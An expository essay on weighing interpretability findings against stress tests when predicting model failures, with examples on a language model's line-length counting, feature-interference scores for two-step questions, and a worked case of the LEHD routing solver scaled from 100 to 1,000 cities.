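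A control experiment tried 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. With most pairs, a newline usually remained the top prediction, but a few, mostly from code, such as `>>` and `}}`, strongly disrupted it. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more, which is stronger evidence than a single successful example. But testing the same pairs without analyzing the heads would also have found the failure, along with several disruptive strings that the analysis had not singled out. The analysis mainly contributed a reason to try inserting such strings.

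The analysis also took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) report that they began by training probes for the wrong quantities, and that dozens of features looked alike until the team tested them on synthetic text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up, finds that automatically written descriptions of features can be misleading. A tester who relied on such a description could build the wrong test.

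The findings also suggest a test of scale, using text wrapped at well over 150 characters, the greatest width in the study's synthetic data. Ten features represent counts from 1 to 150, and those for higher counts respond to wider ranges, so the model's count should get less precise on long lines. The illusion doesn't test this because it leaves the line length unchanged.

### Predicting failures from the angles between features

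Researchers can also use internal findings to rank a large set of possible inputs. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which combinations of concepts a language model will handle badly, without running it on those combinations. One of their tasks uses two-step questions. For example, to give the birth year of *1984*'s author, a model has to identify the author and then find his birth year. The researchers kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately, so errors came from combining the two steps.

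The method assumes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. If two features that a question needs point in similar directions, each may interfere with reading the other. The interference score is

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

where S is the set of features relevant to the question and a_i is the direction of feature i. With two features, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them: 0 at 90°, 0.25 at 60° and 0.43 at 30°. To calculate it, the researchers record the activations for each part of the question separately and subtract the average activation for similar prompts.

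For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy is −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by score. (The appendix gives a strength of 0.885 for what appears to be the same analysis.) Averaging over a group cancels out most of the variation between individual questions. For single questions, the correlation is only −0.210, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 if the scores were normally distributed.

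| Model | Correlation, single questions | Average precision | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

Average precision is the share of flagged questions that the model gets wrong, averaged over detection rates. A random ranking would score about the failure rate, and the interference score does only modestly better in all three models. With failure rates this high, randomly chosen questions would also expose many errors.

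The ranking is more useful where failures are rarer. In a second task, Llama-3.2-3B had to recall facts in ten languages. It failed on 22% of the Dutch questions, and the ranking reached an average precision of 42%. In two other models, the ranking's average precision exceeded the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which may store some facts directly in Chinese and so have nothing to combine.

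A tester who can run only a few inputs depends on the top of the ranking being accurate. In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first 10% of the ranked two-step questions, so the questions with the highest scores were not reliably the hardest.

The method also needs some results from combined questions, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of them to choose which layer to measure. Subtracting the averages is essential too. Without it, the correlation for single questions changes sign, to +0.178, because groups of similar prompts differ in both typical score and typical accuracy. A tester could then end up running the easiest questions first.

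To test how much the angles reveal about an individual network, the researchers used 75 copies of a small transformer. The copies were trained on identical data from SCAN, a synthetic language of commands such as "jump twice", and differed only in their random seed. For each copy, the researchers compared how well its own scores and those of the other 74 predicted its failures. On average, a copy's own scores ranked 42nd from the worst out of 75, slightly better than the 38th place expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so the angles may be more useful for choosing test inputs than for choosing between copies of a network.

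### A solver trained on 100 cities and wanted at 1,000

The same approach can guide testing of a routing solver. Suppose a delivery firm has LEHD, trained on uniform 100-city maps, and wants to use it for 1,000 stops, many of them in towns. Askari and colleagues measured the optimality gaps in this example, but the internal readings are hypothetical.

The firm sets its threshold in advance: a mean gap of at most 5% on maps with 1,000 cities. The mean is calculated separately for each layout, using one greedy tour per map.

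**Size ladder.** The firm tests uniform maps of up to 500 cities. Extrapolating LEHD's gaps to 1,000 cities gives a result below the threshold with either a power law or an exponential, so the firm has no reason from this test to reject the solver on uniform maps.

**Logit spread.** The firm measures every attention head in the decoder on 100-city maps. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of the 48 heads have a spread of about 5.5. By the dispersion formula, each of these heads can put half its attention on one city only when there are at most 246 cities. LEHD's decoder processes only the remaining cities, so a 1,000-city map would exceed that limit for roughly the first 750 decisions. If these heads need to focus on a single city, most of the excess tour length should come from early decisions.

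**Activation range.** The firm then squeezes 100-city maps into a square with sides of 0.32, to match the density of 1,000-city maps. Suppose 0.1% of activations on new ordinary maps fall outside the range recorded earlier, compared with 6% on the squeezed maps. Short distances would then be enough to push activations out of range, even with no extra cities.

LEHD looks only a few cities ahead, so on a clustered map it might leave a city behind in a cluster and have to make a long trip back dozens of steps later. A solver with POMO's fixed sweep would have a different problem on the same map. Askari and colleagues attribute POMO's poor results on clustered maps to unnecessary jumps between clusters.

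**Targeted layouts.** These findings suggest three tests at 1,000 cities:

- Clustered maps combine short distances with long jumps, so the gap should be much larger than on uniform maps.
- Implosion maps have short distances but no separate clusters. A large gap here would suggest that short distances are part of the problem.
- Explosion maps are a control. They change the layout without packing many cities into a small area, so the gap should stay close to the uniform one.

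The best test depends on the suspected cause. If the firm suspects the similar-looking neighbours that Wang and colleagues describe, it could test the policy on a 100-city map made of 50 close pairs, which isolates that explanation without adding cities.

The table shows the results, along with those for expansion maps, which the internal findings gave no reason to test.

| Layout, 1,000 cities | Reason for the test | LEHD | LEHD retrained on clusters |
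|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Top of the size ladder | 3.21% | 1.76% |
| Clustered | Short distances and long jumps | 9.58% | 2.76% |
| Implosion | Short distances | 7.96% | 1.85% |
| Explosion | Control | 3.83% | 2.45% |
| Expansion | Part of the standard set | 5.58% | 2.37% |

The results match all three expectations, but they were already published when this example was put together, so they aren't evidence that the method works. They do show how targeted tests can separate possible causes. Implosion maps produce about three quarters of the increase seen on clustered maps, which points to short distances more than to the limited look-ahead. This explanation is tentative because the layouts also differ in other ways.

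The firm would have missed the failure on expansion maps if it had run only the targeted tests, or if it had tested that layout only at 500 cities, where the gap was 2.72%. It would have found every one of these failures without any internal measurements if it had run all seven of Askari and colleagues' layouts from the start. Targeted tests are most useful when the firm can test only a few layouts, or when none of the standard ones contains the suspected difficulty.

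LEHD meets the threshold on uniform, explosion, grid and mixed maps, but not on clustered, implosion or expansion maps, so the firm shouldn't use it unchanged for towns.

An easy repair to try first is the attention scaling proposed by Xiao and colleagues. But even if it helped LEHD on clustered maps as much as in the best case that *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* reports on uniform maps, the gap would still be 5.1%.

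Retraining on clustered maps is the better choice. The retrained version stays below 3% on all seven layouts at 1,000 cities, although it is slightly worse than the original on uniform 100-city maps.

Until the new version is ready, the firm can restrict the old one by problem size. On clustered maps, LEHD's gap was 2.61% at 200 cities and 5.41% at 500, so 200 is the largest tested size at which it meets the threshold. The restriction may also need a minimum size, because POMO's gap on CVRP instances in the grid layout was 66% with 20 customers and 10% with 50.

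A firm with several solvers could also switch between them. Lassoued and colleagues built a selector that picks the variant with the lowest estimated cost for each combination of training size and target size. The selector gave shorter routes than their reference solver in eight of nine combinations involving sizes it had not used before.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

| | Internal measurement | Stress test |
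|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Inputs at the training size, access to activations, and often other trained networks to show what a value implies | Inputs at the new size, plus reference solutions unless the aim is only to rank solvers |
| Cost | One pass over small maps for a logit spread; much researcher time for a full mechanism | Minutes to run a fast solver on 1,000-city maps; hours to compute the reference tours |
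| How early it warns | Before any larger input exists | Once the tester can obtain or generate larger inputs |
| Failures it misses | Those caused by parts nobody examined, or by changes that appear only at larger sizes | Those at untested sizes, on untested layouts or in rare cases |
| Strength of evidence | Indirect, unless a proof covers the network | Direct for the kinds of input tested, weaker beyond them |

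### When the two disagree

In the worked assessment, the illustrative logit spreads suggest that eight heads lose focus well before 1,000 cities, but LEHD's measured gap on uniform maps is acceptable. That stress test should count for more because it measures the outcome the firm cares about. Predicting failure from the logit spreads also requires assuming that those heads need to focus on one city.

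A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much more it can count. Suppose 30% of comparable solvers miss the threshold at 1,000 cities. An internal warning appears in 70% of those solvers and in 30% of the good ones. A stress test wrongly passes 5% of the bad solvers and correctly passes 98% of the good ones. If the two methods make independent errors, the odds that a solver is bad after a warning and a pass are

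$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.05}{0.98} \approx 0.05$$

The warning alone raises the risk from 30% to 50%, but the passed test then lowers it to about 5%. With no internal warning but a failed test, the risk is about 90%. A reassuring internal measurement should therefore never override a failed test. For example, the connectivity networks had enough layers for paths of 9 steps but still failed on two chains of ten nodes.

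Internal findings matter more for inputs that nobody has tested. If the firm later wants to use LEHD on 2,000 cities, its results at 1,000 are weak evidence of whether the eight heads will cause trouble there, so the warning is a good reason to test at 2,000 first. Similarly, anyone using the graph network that judged reachability by distance should first test it on graphs with heavier edges, even though it passed every published test.

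A mathematical proof can provide more assurance than any finite set of tests because it can cover every size. If a network with such a proof fails a test, the tester should check whether the inputs meet the proof's conditions and whether the code matches the network described in the proof. The failure still rules out using the network on those inputs until someone finds the cause.
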